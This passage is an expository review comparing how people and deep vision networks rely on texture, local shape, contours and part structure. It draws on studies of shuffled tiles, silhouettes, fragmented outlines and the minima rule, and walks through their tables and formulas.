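### Weakening one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues proposed weakening a single cue and measuring how much accuracy falls, using pictures without a second, competing category. They took 800 photographs, 50 for each of 16 categories, and altered each in four ways. To disrupt global shape, they cut the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid, which has tiles about 37 pixels wide and cuts through ears, wheels and handles. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to grey.

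Each of the twenty participants saw only one version of any photograph, in the same brief masked display. They chose from written category names instead of icons and had an extra button for "not clear". A network's answer counted as correct only if the right category's total probability exceeded 0.5. The table gives accuracy after each alteration as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

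| Viewer or network | 9 tiles shuffled (global shape) | 36 tiles shuffled (local shape) | Surface smoothed (texture) | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (convolutional) | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
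| ViT (transformer) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP (vision-language) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Shuffling the small tiles harmed the ResNet-50 with basic training by far the most, while smoothing the surface reduced its accuracy by about a fifth. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias and rely mainly on local shape. The same ordering held for 88% of the 1,000 ImageNet labels. The exceptions included zebras, corn and spiders' webs, which have strong repeating patterns. Newer networks depended less on local shape. A modern training recipe alone raised ResNet-50's score on the small tiles from 28% to 62%, and CLIP scored within a percentage point of people. EfficientNet showed no such improvement.

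The rule for counting answers exaggerates the gap somewhat. When the researchers dropped the threshold and took the category with the highest total as the answer, the basic ResNet-50 kept 36% on the small tiles and ConvNeXtV2 kept 75%. The order of the cues stayed the same.

Besides breaking up local shape, shuffling creates a false edge along every seam and disrupts many of the small squares that a network like BagNet works from. About 43% of the 33-pixel squares in a picture lie wholly inside one tile of the 3 by 3 grid, but only about 2% do in the 6 by 6 grid. BagNet might therefore lose most of its accuracy on the small tiles whatever mixture of texture and contour it uses.

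The alterations were not equally strong either. By Burgert and colleagues' own measurements, smoothing left about half of the fine surface detail, whereas shuffling 36 tiles left less than a fifth of the edge structure in place. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, set out to compare the cues at equal strength. They weakened texture by blurring the picture, and shape by warping it like a rubber sheet, which bends objects without cutting them up. To put both kinds of damage on one scale, they measured simple patterns of light and colour in each image and found the combinations that best separate the 16 categories in unaltered photographs. If J is the spread between the categories' averages divided by the spread within categories, the damage is

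1 − J(altered images) ÷ J(original images)

A score of 0 means the categories are as easy to separate as before, and a drop in J from 4 to 3 gives a score of 0.25. At equal scores, all five convolutional networks in the study lost more accuracy under blur than under warping. By this measure, texture again ranks above shape as a cue the networks rely on.

This reversal also depends on the choice of tools. Blur removes fine contours along with textures such as fur. At a typical setting, it reduced fine detail to about 30% of its original level and a measure of how well the edges match the original to 57%. Warping can move an ear without destroying its corners. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their index makes the comparison fairer without isolating either cue, and they did not ask people to label the altered images. Still, the two studies' results disagree less than their conclusions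 do. In both, convolutional networks performed fairly well when large pieces of the picture moved or bent, and worse when an alteration broke up or blurred the small pieces.

### New surfaces on 3D objects

It is hard to remove the surface texture of an object in a photograph without also removing the shading that shows its depth. Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, avoided this problem by starting from 3D computer models. They rendered 100 models from ten categories, including elephants, butterflies, mugs and phones, from 12 directions each, with a plain white surface on a black background. They then combined each rendering with 100 photographs of texture to make 120,000 images. For example, an elephant might have the surface of a butterfly but keep its own shading and the shadows that its parts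 cast on one another. A second set of 120,000 images had the same outlines filled with flat texture.

In the first experiment, 125 students sorted a sample of the images by shape and then sorted others by texture. The researchers also ran the full sets through five networks: three ResNet-50s with different training and two transformers, ViT and Swin. Random guessing among the ten categories would be right 10% of the time.

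| | Shape named, flat texture | Shape named, with shading | Texture named, flat texture | Texture named, with shading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87% | 92% | 56% | about 58% |
| Networks, average | 35% | 46% | 27% | 19% |

The two rows are not strictly comparable, because people were told which cue to report, while each network gave a single answer. Cutler and colleagues point out that this difference cannot explain the gap in naming shapes. Even if every texture answer were counted as a shape answer, the networks would reach only about 61% on the flat images, compared with 87% for people.

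Shading and shadows added 11 percentage points to the networks' accuracy on shape and 5 to people's. Internal edges, such as the line where an elephant's ear overlaps its flank, appear in these images only where the shading or a shadow changes abruptly. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of those edges from the effect of smooth shading.

A second experiment varied the viewpoint. When an object faced the viewer or stood in profile, people named its shape correctly 95% of the time with or without shading. When it faced away, they were right 85% of the time without shading and 94% with it. The networks showed the opposite pattern, gaining 12 points from shading in the familiar views and only 8 in the unfamiliar ones. Cutler and colleagues infer that people use shading to work out an object's solid form when its outline is ambiguous, while for networks shading is another surface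 pattern, most useful when it resembles the training photographs. The evidence about people is weaker because they had little room to improve on the familiar views, but this does not explain why networks gained less from the views in which the outline gives the least information.

The ResNet-50 with ordinary training had a shape bias of 56% on the flat images and 69% on the shaded ones, compared with 22% on the older cue-conflict images. In the flat and shaded images, the texture covered only the object and the background was black. The higher shape bias therefore fits Burgert's complaint about textured backgrounds, although the images also differ from the cue-conflict ones in many other ways. A ResNet-50 trained on both stylised and ordinary photographs scored only slightly higher than the ordinary one, with 58% on the flat images and 72% on the shaded ones.

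Cutler and colleagues then retrained only the last step of ViT, which leaves the features it computes unchanged and alters only their weights in the final decision. The share of shaded images in which ViT named the shape rose from 62% to 97.7%. After retraining, ViT also named the shape in 83.4% of the flat images, though it had been retrained only on shaded ones. The test included objects and images from the retraining, so these figures overstate how well ViT would do on new ones. They still indicate that ViT already extracted much of the information about shape but gave it too little weight. This is the distinction between preference and ability that Burgert's team had insisted on.

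### Why a new surface matters more to a network

A network may also depend on texture without representing it as people perceive it. In *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, 2026), 51 people saw three textures for 200 milliseconds and picked the odd one out. The types of texture that people tended to confuse also had similar internal representations in three transformers, but not in VGG-19, a convolutional network. This correlation is based on six pairings of texture types and a single convolutional network, and participants did not have to name objects. The result is a reason not to assume that a network that relies on texture responds to the same patterns a person would notice, but it does not show which cue determines the label a network gives.

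"Reliance on local features" fits the evidence better than "texture bias", which is a fair name for what older convolutional networks do with stylised images but not a good general description. ResNet-50 strongly favours texture on the cue-conflict images, favours neither cue clearly on Kim's images, and favours shape on Cutler's. "Reliance on local features" covers both texture, such as fur, and local shape, such as the corner of an ear. It also doesn't require anyone to separate the two, which neither blurring nor shuffling does.

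This description fits older convolutional networks best. For newer ones, the shuffling results are harder to interpret, because a viewer who can still name most objects in pictures cut into 36 shuffled tiles must be relying on fragments. CLIP scores almost as well as people on that test, which shows that it can use local evidence, but not necessarily that it uses the whole shape. People clearly can use local evidence too, but they differ from networks in what else they can use when that evidence is misleading.

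A new surface changes nearly every small square of an object at once, which removes evidence for the right category and often adds evidence for another. Both effects make a network that adds up local evidence less likely to choose the right category. The network's wrong answer need not be the category of the new surface. On Cutler's flat images, more than a third of the networks' answers named neither the shape nor the texture. The outlines remained intact in those images, and people could use them to name the shape 87% of the time. The gap between people and networks is smaller when the surface only loses detail, without adding evidence for another category. With smoothing in Burgert's experiment, people lost about 2% of their accuracy, CLIP 5%, and the ResNet-50 with basic training 20%. A ragged outline should cause similar trouble for a network that depends on local shape, since it disrupts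 many short edges at once but leaves the overall form in place.

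## Recognition from the outline

People can name an object with a ragged edge because they recognise the overall shape of its outline. The visual system has to infer this shape from many short edges between light and dark areas in the image. It must work out which edges belong to the same contour, which side of the contour is the object, and what kind of object has that shape.

### From pieces of edge to an object

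Neurons in V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, each respond to edges at a particular angle in a small part of the scene. An object's contour is often broken because something covers part of it or the object is the same colour as the background. Viewers join the pieces that lie along a smooth path. The Gestalt psychologists, who studied how people group parts into wholes, called this tendency "good continuation", and vision scientists call the process contour integration. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) cites recordings from animals in which V1 neurons respond strongly when the edge fragments in view line up, and evidence of linking in V4, further along the visual pathway.

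A contour separates two regions but usually gives a shape to only one of them. In a drawing associated with the psychologist Edgar Rubin, viewers see either a vase or two faces in profile, depending on which side they assign the line to. Vision scientists call this assignment border ownership. People do it effortlessly in everyday scenes, and it lets them treat the edge of a zebra differently from the edges of its stripes. In a line drawing of a cat, the paper inside the outline is as white as the paper around it, but viewers take the enclosed area to be the cat. *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026) points to cave paintings and cartoons as signs of how much human recognition depends on contours.

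In 1954, the psychologist Fred Attneave published a drawing of a cat, made by marking the points where its outline bends most and joining them with straight lines. Hardly any edge of a real cat is straight, so the drawing gets local shape wrong almost everywhere, yet people see a cat at once. The drawing does preserve the positions of those points relative to one another. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, take this as evidence that people recognise an object from the relations between stretches of contour more than from the stretches themselves.

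Any outline can be described as a sum of waves around a closed path, which separates its coarse form from its fine detail. Slow waves, which repeat only a few times around the path, determine whether the object is long or squat and where its large bulges lie. Rapid waves, which repeat many times, add small bumps and notches. Roughening an edge mostly changes the rapid waves. *Differential sensitivity of humans and deep networks to the amplitude and phase* (Baker, Wilder and Elder, 2024) reports that people are much more sensitive to the slow waves than networks trained on ImageNet are.

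### Glass animals, drawings and silhouettes

Baker and colleagues (2018) gave AlexNet and VGG-19 pictures in which shape was the main or only evidence of an object's identity. All the objects belonged to ImageNet categories, and people had no trouble naming them. The table shows how often the correct label was among a network's top five labels.

| Pictures | VGG-19 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes filled with another object's surface | 8 of 40 | Not tested |
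| Glass figurines | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Outline drawings | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Black silhouettes | 20 of 40 | 15 of 40 |

The pictures in the first row are an early kind of cue-conflict image. VGG-19's first choice matched the shape for 5 of them and the surface for 4, so for most it matched neither. Shape helped much more with manufactured objects than with animals. The correct shape label was among the network's top five for 7 of 20 objects and 1 of 20 animals. For an airplane with the fur of an otter, the top three labels were "hatchet", "nail" and "hook".

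A glass figurine has the shape of the thing it depicts but not its usual material. VGG-19 labelled a glass goose "web site", a glass polar bear "can opener" and a glass fox "chain". It ranked "grand piano" second for one glass piano but failed on five others of much the same shape. Overall shape is therefore a poor explanation for the one near success, and something particular to that photograph must have helped.

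VGG-19 did no better with drawings, which have no misleading surface. On average, it ranked the right label 328th out of 1,000. "Envelope" was its first or second choice for 14 of the 40 drawings, and "corkscrew" for 10. Small pieces of a photograph of a white envelope with black writing look like small pieces of a line drawing. Other wrong answers, such as "hook" and "safety pin", suggest that the network treated the thin black line as the object itself. A viewer who sees the line as the boundary of the area inside it would not make that mistake, and Baker and colleagues note that these networks have no obvious way to link the line to that area.

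The silhouettes are the best evidence in the study that networks use the form of an object. All 40 were plain black, so only their contours could tell them apart, and VGG-19 had the correct label in its top five for half of them. When the researchers kept only the outlines of the same silhouettes, that number fell to 3. The contour was the same in both versions, but VGG-19 could use it only as the edge of a dark region. VGG-19 also did worse when the silhouettes changed colour, with 7 correct for white on black and 9 for red on white. For a red cannon, its top five included "fire engine".

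One of the silhouettes was a bear simplified, like Attneave's cat, to mostly straight edges. People recognized the bear, but VGG-19 gave "black bear" a probability of 0.03%, below the 0.1% expected from random guessing. Its leading answers included "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch", which are not shaped like a bear but all have straight edges joined by short curves. Based on errors like this one, Baker and colleagues hypothesized that the networks respond to short stretches of contour and ignore how they fit together. This would also explain why the networks did better on manufactured objects, since a hammer's claw is distinctive by itself, unlike an animal's back.

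### Sawtooth edges and scrambled parts

To test the hypothesis, the researchers took six silhouettes for which VGG-19 had the correct label among its top five guesses and made two new versions of each. For one version, they rearranged the parts, which ruined the global shape but kept most of the short stretches of contour. For the other, they kept the global shape but cut small teeth all along the edge.

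With the silhouettes' parts scrambled, VGG-19 still ranked the correct label in its top five for five of the six objects. The exception was the shirt, for which it gave "sweatshirt". On average, the probability of the correct label was 2.3 times higher for the original silhouettes than for the scrambled ones. With sawtooth edges, none of the six correct labels reached the top five, and their average rank was 96th. Their probabilities were 59 times higher for the original silhouettes than for the sawtooth ones.

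Ten students saw the scrambled silhouettes for one second each, mixed with 24 ordinary ones, and wrote down what each showed. They then did the task again with no time limit. Ten other students did the same with the sawtooth versions. The table gives the percentage who named each object.

| Object | Scrambled, one second | Scrambled, no limit | Sawtooth, one second | Sawtooth, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
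| Camel | 40% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Hammer | 10% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Microphone | 40% | 30% | 90% | 100% |
| Warplane | 20% | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Shirt | 20% | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| Violin | 40% | 80% | 70% | 90% |

In one second, people named 92% of the sawtooth objects and 23% of the scrambled ones. The students in the scrambled test correctly named 97% of ordinary silhouettes. The 23% figure comes from the paper's account of the results, but the abstract gives 28%, which matches the average of the percentages for the separate objects.

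The opposite results for people and VGG-19 rest on only six images, ten people per test and a network design from 2014. The researchers also picked silhouettes that VGG-19 could already recognise, which was necessary for the test but left out the half of the earlier set on which it failed. Its good score on the scrambled objects shows that the layout of the parts had little effect on its answers, not that it recognised the objects better than people did. Every student remarked that a scrambled object was not a real example of its category, but VGG-19 could not express this distinction because it has no label for "parts of a hammer".

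VGG-19 often labelled the sawtooth silhouettes as poodles, curly-coated retrievers or Scotch terriers, presumably because a jagged edge resembles the edge of a shaggy coat. So the teeth removed evidence for the correct category and, like a new surface, also added evidence for another. People must have noticed the teeth too, since they are plainly visible, but gave them little weight in deciding what the object was.

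People could still recognize some of the scrambled objects. Given time, eight of the ten students named the scrambled violin, almost as many as named the version with a sawtooth edge. One student described a scrambled violin as pieces of a broken guitar. People can evidently use distinctive parts to identify an object's category when the outline doesn't help, though the students took longer this way and could not identify the hammer.

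### Circles made of corners

VGG-19 and AlexNet had learned from photographs, where the local and global shape of an object nearly always agree, so their training may not have required them to distinguish the two. In 2020, the same group, Baker, Lu and colleagues, tested whether other training would help. In *Local features and global shape information in object classification*, they retrained AlexNet to sort outline drawings into circles and squares, using 16,000 images of different sizes and positions. They retrained only the last step in one version and the whole network in another. Both learned the task well, with error rates of 1.7% and 1.0%.

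They then showed the networks eight figures whose pieces conflicted with their overall shape. Four were squares with sides made of small half-circles, and four were circles with rims made of corners. Both versions classified six of the eight by their pieces, labeling all four squares "circle" and labeling the circles "square" unless the corners were very small. VGG-19 classified all eight the same way.

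In their next attempt, the researchers drew circles and squares out of straight lines, squiggles, clouds and stars, so that the pieces gave no clue to the overall shape. A cloud, for example, was as likely to belong to a square as to a circle. After training on these figures, AlexNet classified six of the eight test figures by their overall shape. VGG-19 improved less, to four of eight.

Further tests undermined the apparent finding that AlexNet had learned global shape. When the researchers broke four of the figures into disconnected fragments, AlexNet gave each the same label with about the same confidence. When they drew a circle out of fewer and larger corners, it classified the circle as a square with 85% confidence. They also placed short, randomly angled lines around circles and squares. AlexNet classified 1,350 of the 1,369 circles correctly but only 59 of the 1,369 squares, an overall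 accuracy of 51%, which is no better than guessing. (The paper gives 59.3%, apparently from dividing by 2,378 images instead of 2,738.) Baker and colleagues concluded that the training had led AlexNet to rely on coarser detectors, which blur a row of small corners into a smooth curve. The network was using longer pieces of contour but still did not represent how they fit together.

One objection is that AlexNet had only two labels to choose from. Fragments of a circle still look more like a circle than a square, and people forced to choose might also pick "circle." The researchers partly answered this by checking the raw scores, which can both be low when neither label fits, and found no drop for the fragmented figures. They offered no similar measurements for people, though few readers will doubt that people see a square made of half-circles as a square.

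The group also retrained a ResNet-50 that had already been trained on Geirhos's stylised photographs, which had increased its preference for shape over texture. It called nearly every test figure a circle, including a rhombus. This doesn't show that the network used global shape, but such a strong bias towards one answer makes it hard to tell what evidence it did use. A drawing of a dog made of a few rectangles is a simpler case. People see the dog immediately, but AlexNet, with its original ImageNet labels, gave 32 other objects a higher probability than any of its 120 or so dog labels.

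### Contours broken into fragments

All these tests involved a few old networks. Lonnqvist and colleagues tested 1,038 networks, including convolutional networks and vision transformers whose training sets ranged from a few hundred images to 5 billion. They started with photographs of objects from 12 everyday categories, such as bananas, boots and sewing machines, and replaced each object's contours with separate marks. Some pictures used short lines that followed the contour's direction, and others used round spots, which show the contour's position but not its direction. The number of marks varied in nine steps, from 12% to 100% of the maximum that would fit without overlapping.

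Twenty-five people saw the lines and 25 saw the spots. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and the viewer picked one of 12 categories, so guessing would be right 8.3% of the time. People saw the sparsest pictures first, which may have given them practice before the easier ones. However, ten other people who saw only the densest fragmented pictures, along with complete contours and photographs, did equally well.

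The researchers could test 621 of the networks directly, by matching ImageNet labels to the 12 categories. They also gave all 1,038 a new final step, trained on 120 fragmented pictures, so that a network would not fail just because its usual labels fitted the task badly. People and most networks did very well on complete contours and on photographs. On the fragmented pictures, accuracy rose roughly with the natural logarithm of x, the percentage of marks shown:

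people: accuracy = 0.29 ln(x) − 0.51

networks with their usual labels: accuracy = 0.04 ln(x) − 0.03

networks with a new final step: accuracy = 0.09 ln(x) + 0.03

Under these formulas, doubling the number of marks raises accuracy by about 20 percentage points for people, 3 for the networks tested directly, and 6 for the networks with a new final step. The values below come from the same formulas.

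| Marks shown | People | Networks, usual labels | Networks, new final step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 7% | 25% |
| 35% | 52% | 11% | 35% |
| 100% | 83% | 15% | 44% |

With very few marks, the networks with a new final step did about as well as people. People gained far more from each added mark, so the gap grew as marks were added. This would be expected if people were joining the marks into a contour, since each new mark also shows how its neighbours connect. The networks fell behind even though their new final step had learned from fragmented pictures of the same 12 categories, while people had practised only on other objects.

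People also did better with lines than with spots. Lines that point along the contour are easier to link, so Lonnqvist and colleagues call this difference the integration bias. If someone gets 60% right with lines and 50% with spots, their integration bias is 10 percentage points. The networks also had an integration bias, though it was smaller on average, and networks with a larger bias tended to recognise the fragmented objects better.

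A network's accuracy correlated strongly with the size of its training set (a correlation of 0.81), and the type of network mattered much less. Only the networks trained on billions of images came near human accuracy. GPT-4o (May 2024 version), a commercial vision-language model, reached nearly human accuracy with no extra training. Failure to recognise an object from a broken outline is therefore common among deep networks but not inherent to them.

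These are correlations, and networks trained on huge datasets differ from the others in more than dataset size. The researchers therefore also trained small ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet and fragmented versions of its photographs. These networks acquired an integration bias, and on cue-conflict images they favoured shape even more than the network trained on stylised photographs, but they became slightly worse at recognising ordinary colour pictures. Training on complete contours instead had almost no effect, so the change came from practice with broken contours and not just from familiarity with line drawings.

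People can hardly have acquired their own ability by seeing that many pictures. Viewing 5 billion images at one a second would take about 158 years, and preschool children already recognise objects much better than current AI models, according to Temple University's *New research reveals superior visual perception in humans compared with AI* (2025). People and the largest networks may reach similar accuracy in different ways, or the photographs used to train the networks may be a poor substitute for what a child sees. Lonnqvist and colleagues favour the second explanation, pointing out that photographers tend to choose clear views, so partly hidden objects are rarer in photographs than in life.

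### Linking without feedback

Vision scientists have generally attributed contour integration to feedback in the brain and to connections between neurons within the same area. AlexNet is a one-way, or feedforward, network, so it has neither. If contour integration needs these mechanisms, no amount of training would enable AlexNet to do it.

Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025), in *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, showed that a feedforward network can detect a contour made of separate pieces. Each display contained 256 small striped patches in a loose grid. In half the displays, 12 of the patches lined up along a hidden path, and in the other half the patches in those places pointed in random directions. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the output of each layer of AlexNet to tell the two kinds apart. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy never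 exceeded 60% with an untrained AlexNet. It peaked at 68% with one trained on ImageNet and reached 94.3% with one trained further on the task itself.

The network used the alignment of the patches. Its accuracy fell almost to chance when each patch was moved up to 8 pixels off the path, about half the patch's width. Neighbouring patches were still close together and at similar angles, but they no longer formed a smooth line.

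Restricting the training paths also brought the retrained network's results on individual displays closer to people's. Seventy-eight people chose which of two displays contained a path, and they did worse as the paths curved more sharply. A network trained on paths of every curvature didn't share this weakness, and its results for individual displays correlated with theirs at only 0.19. When the network was trained only on paths that turned by 20 degrees from one patch to the next, the correlation was 0.77, close to the limit of 0.79 that the consistency of the human answers allowed.

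This shows that a feedforward network can link contours, but not how the brain does it. Doshi and colleagues say they don't assume that people learn to do so by training on such a task. The result is also consistent with that of Lonnqvist's team, because the tasks and training differed. AlexNet was trained specifically to report whether a line was present, whereas Lonnqvist's networks had to name an object from a broken outline, most of them with little or no training on such outlines.

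Another of Doshi's experiments helps to explain why ordinary training teaches networks so little about contours. The researchers built variants of AlexNet, called PinholeNets, whose units at the last convolutional layer received information from squares only 11 to 33 pixels wide, compared with 195 pixels in AlexNet. When trained to find contours from that layer, the PinholeNets reached 52% to 71% accuracy, compared with 89% for AlexNet. Yet their top-choice accuracy on ImageNet photographs was 46% to 54%, and AlexNet scored only about 10 points higher than the worst of them. A network that can barely follow a contour can therefore do nearly as well as AlexNet at classifying photographs, the task on which networks usually train. Brendel and Bethge's BagNet had led to the same conclusion about small patches in general.

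### Silhouettes filled with crosses

Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a much larger comparison of people and networks on silhouettes in *iScience* in September 2026. They tested more than 200 networks of different types on 240 images from 48 everyday categories, according to dpa-AFX's German wire story *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*. Some images were plain black silhouettes, and some showed only a texture, such as fur. Others showed many small copies of an object side by side, which kept its internal details but removed its usual outline.

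No network reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures in every condition, and the networks did worse than people whenever only the silhouette could identify the object. According to dpa-AFX, models trained on images and text were more like people overall, but lost that advantage when the global shape was disrupted or was the only cue. Press accounts give no accuracy figures, so the size of the gap is hard to judge from them. Deutschlandfunk's *Menschen sind noch deutlich besser in Bilderkennung als KI-Programme* (2026) quotes He's view that current models are by no means as human-like as people often assume.

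The team also filled the silhouettes of animals and objects with many small crosses. People still named them easily, but most networks did not, and labelled cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window screens or chain mail. Unlike Attneave's cat, these images keep the outline intact and add an irrelevant pattern inside it. The wrong answers are understandable, because a cat-shaped area full of crosses does contain a grid of crosses, and the networks may still have extracted something from the outline. Retraining just the last step helped the vision transformer that Cutler and colleagues tested and might help here too, though the 2020 experiments with circles and squares give reason to doubt it, at least for older networks.

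Researchers at the University of Auckland found results that seem to conflict with this. The commercial models they tested recognised objects from outlines and silhouettes but failed simpler visual tasks. Differences between the models may explain part of the conflict, since Lonnqvist's results suggest that training on vast numbers of images helps with outlines, and GPT-4o did nearly as well as people on broken ones. The tests also used different standards. Kato and He's team compared models with people on the same set of images, and a model can recognise many silhouettes yet still make more errors than people do. Also, a plain outline or silhouette, unlike the crosses, has nothing inside it to suggest another category.

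In people, recognising an outline appears to build on more basic abilities, such as linking edges and telling an object from its background. A model that names the silhouette of a cat but fails at simpler visual tasks has probably not gone through the same steps. It may instead have seen enough silhouettes and drawings in training to connect them with names directly. If so, it could do well on familiar kinds of outline and still fail when someone roughens the edge or fills the inside with crosses.

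## How human vision divides an object into parts

Linking edges and separating an object from its background gives a viewer an outline. To categorize the object, the viewer must also compare that outline with memory. If this comparison took account of every bend, a mug with a chipped rim would match no familiar mug. Several theories propose instead that people describe an object as a few parts in particular positions. Most small changes would then barely affect the description, unless they added, removed or moved a part. A useful test of each theory is to compare a mug with a chipped rim, which still has all its parts, with a mug that has lost its handle.

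*Parts of recognition* (Hoffman and Richards, 1984) gives two practical reasons for recognizing objects by their parts. First, viewers never see a whole object at once, because they cannot see its back and other things often cover some of its front. A list of parts can still identify the object when only some of them are visible. Second, parts help with objects that bend. A hand looks quite different as a fist and as a victory sign, but the fingers are the same and only their positions change. Describing the hand by its parts avoids storing a separate template for every pose, which would waste memory.

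### Where one part ends and another begins

Hoffman and Richards proposed a rule for finding an object's parts from the curvature of its outline, which measures how quickly the outline changes direction. A circle of radius r has a curvature of 1/r radians per unit of distance. A circle with a radius of 5 cm therefore turns by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) per centimetre, and one with a radius of 1 cm turns by 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per centimetre. A straight line has zero curvature. By convention, curvature is positive where the outline bulges outwards and negative where it bends in towards the object. A negative minimum is a point on an inward bend where the outline turns more sharply than it does just before or after.

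According to the minima rule, human vision divides a silhouette at its negative minima of curvature, the points where the outline bends inwards most sharply. On the profile of a face, these points separate the forehead, nose, upper lip, lower lip and chin. A similar rule divides solid surfaces along the lines where they bend inwards most sharply.

The rule is based on a geometric fact called transversality. When two solid shapes push into each other, their surfaces almost always meet in an inward crease, like the one where a candle enters the icing of a cake. A crease is therefore good evidence that two parts meet there. Xu and Singh (2002) note that parts that grow out of a body, such as limbs, usually have such boundaries too. The rule also works on any shape, because the viewer does not need to know in advance what the parts look like.

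Some of the best evidence that vision divides objects at inward bends comes from pictures in which object and background can be swapped. When a viewer of the vase-and-faces drawing switches from one interpretation to the other, inward bends become outward bends, so the part boundaries should move. They do, and the viewer sees a bowl and a stem where there had been a nose and a chin. In another demonstration, Hoffman and Richards asked which of two half-moons with wavy edges looked more like a third. One had exactly the same edge as the third, but with object and background swapped. The other had a mirror image of that edge, with two of its parts interchanged. Nearly everyone chose the mirror-image one, which had the same parts as the third but a less exact copy of its edge.

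The rule doesn't fully determine an object's parts, because it picks out points on the outline without specifying which ones to join. Singh, Seyranian and Hoffman, in *Parsing silhouettes*, suggest that people prefer the shortest possible cuts, other things being equal. Some negative minima also don't separate parts. For example, the outline of a bending snake curves inward most sharply at one point, but people don't see a boundary between parts there.

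A ragged outline is a harder case for the minima rule because every notch between two teeth is a negative minimum. Taken literally, the rule would cut the sawtooth camel, which people named easily in Baker's experiment, into dozens of pieces. Hoffman and Richards reply that the boundaries depend on the scale at which one examines the shape. At one level a face has a nose, and at the next level down the nose may have a wart. They leave open how vision finds the right levels. To explain why people can ignore a ragged edge, the minima rule therefore needs the further assumption that they can ignore the finest level of parts.

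Hoffman and Singh (1997), in *Salience of visual parts*, propose that a part stands out more if it is larger relative to the whole object, protrudes further, and has stronger boundaries. Under the original rule, a boundary is stronger where the outline bends inwards more sharply. A mug's handle rates highly on all three measures, while a tooth on a ragged edge has strong boundaries but is tiny and hardly protrudes.

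The chip in the rim is a dent. Hoffman and Richards treat dents as "negative parts", like the hollow left when one shape pushes into another and then pulls out. The chip adds a small item to the description but does not change the body, the handle or the joints between them. Removing the handle takes away a prominent part and its boundaries with the body.

### Which changes people notice

If people organise shapes around part boundaries, they should notice a change that creates or removes a boundary more readily than another change of the same size. Barenholtz, Cohen and colleagues (2003), in *Detection of change in shape*, showed people two shapes in succession and asked whether the two differed. Some pairs differed by an inward corner and others by an outward corner of equal size. People were much more accurate when the difference was an inward corner, whether the second shape had gained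 or lost it.

Another possible explanation for this result is that inward bends stand out simply because they are less expected. A closed outline makes one full turn of 360 degrees, so it bends outwards on average. Bertamini and Farrant (2005), in *Detection of change in shape and its relation to part structure*, concluded that inward corners are not more noticeable in themselves. In their account, people notice changes in the sequence of inward and outward bends because these changes are likely to alter the parts they see.

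Later experiments suggest that part structure explains some of the effect that Barenholtz's team found, and that inward bends also have some advantage of their own. People detected a new corner more easily than an equal change to the depth of an existing corner, and the change in depth doesn't alter the sequence of bends. But even when the sequence stayed the same, people still detected inward changes more easily than outward ones.

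Keane, Hayward and Burke (2003), in *Detection of three types of changes to novel objects*, found that the total change in pixels did not predict how well people detected changes to unfamiliar objects. The measures researchers use for the size of changes to network inputs would therefore have been little help in predicting these results.

None of these people had to name an object. Their answers show which features of a shape they noticed and briefly remembered, but a viewer may notice a chip in a mug at once and still call it a mug. In *Part-based representations of visual shape and implications for visual cognition*, Singh and Hoffman (2001) draw on a wider range of experiments to argue that vision finds parts rapidly and early. If so, parts are available in time to help with naming.

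### Simple volumes and how they join

In *Recognition-by-Components*, Biederman (1987) went further than the minima rule and proposed a short list of shapes, called geons, that the parts can have. A geon is the volume that a flat shape, its cross-section, sweeps out as it moves along an axis. A circle moving along a straight line produces a cylinder, a circle that grows as it moves produces a cone, and a circle moving along a curved line produces something like a mug's handle.

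Four properties define a geon. The edges of the cross-section are straight or curved. The cross-section looks the same after both a quarter turn and a reflection, after a reflection only, or after neither. It stays the same size along the axis, expands, or expands and then contracts. The axis is straight or curved. These options give 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 36 geons.

People can tell geons apart by what Biederman calls nonaccidental properties of edges: whether they are straight, curved, parallel or symmetrical, and whether they end at a common point. A curved edge can look straight, but only from a rare angle, so viewers assume that a straight line in an image comes from a straight edge. From most viewpoints, a brick shows three parallel edges along its length and an inner corner where three edges meet in a Y, while a cylinder shows two parallel edges and curved ends.

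Todd and Petrov (2022), in *The many facets of shape*, connect these properties to the mathematics of projection. A straight edge in the world projects to a straight line in any picture, and edges that meet in the world also meet in the picture. Perspective can make parallel edges converge, as railway tracks do, so parallelism is less stable than the other two properties.

This kind of description tolerates small changes because it doesn't rely on exact measurements. A cylinder is still a cylinder if it is slightly wider, and a curved handle is still curved if it bends more tightly. Biederman points out that people are slow and inaccurate at judging exact lengths and degrees of curvature, and often take longer to do so than to recognise a whole object.

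The theory also needs relations between parts. A curved handle on the side of a cylinder makes a cup, and the same handle over the top makes a pail. For any two geons, Biederman counts three relative sizes, an average of 2.4 vertical relations (above, below or beside, which not every object has), two kinds of join, and two choices of surface for the join on each geon. The number of possible relations is

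3 × 2.4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 57.6

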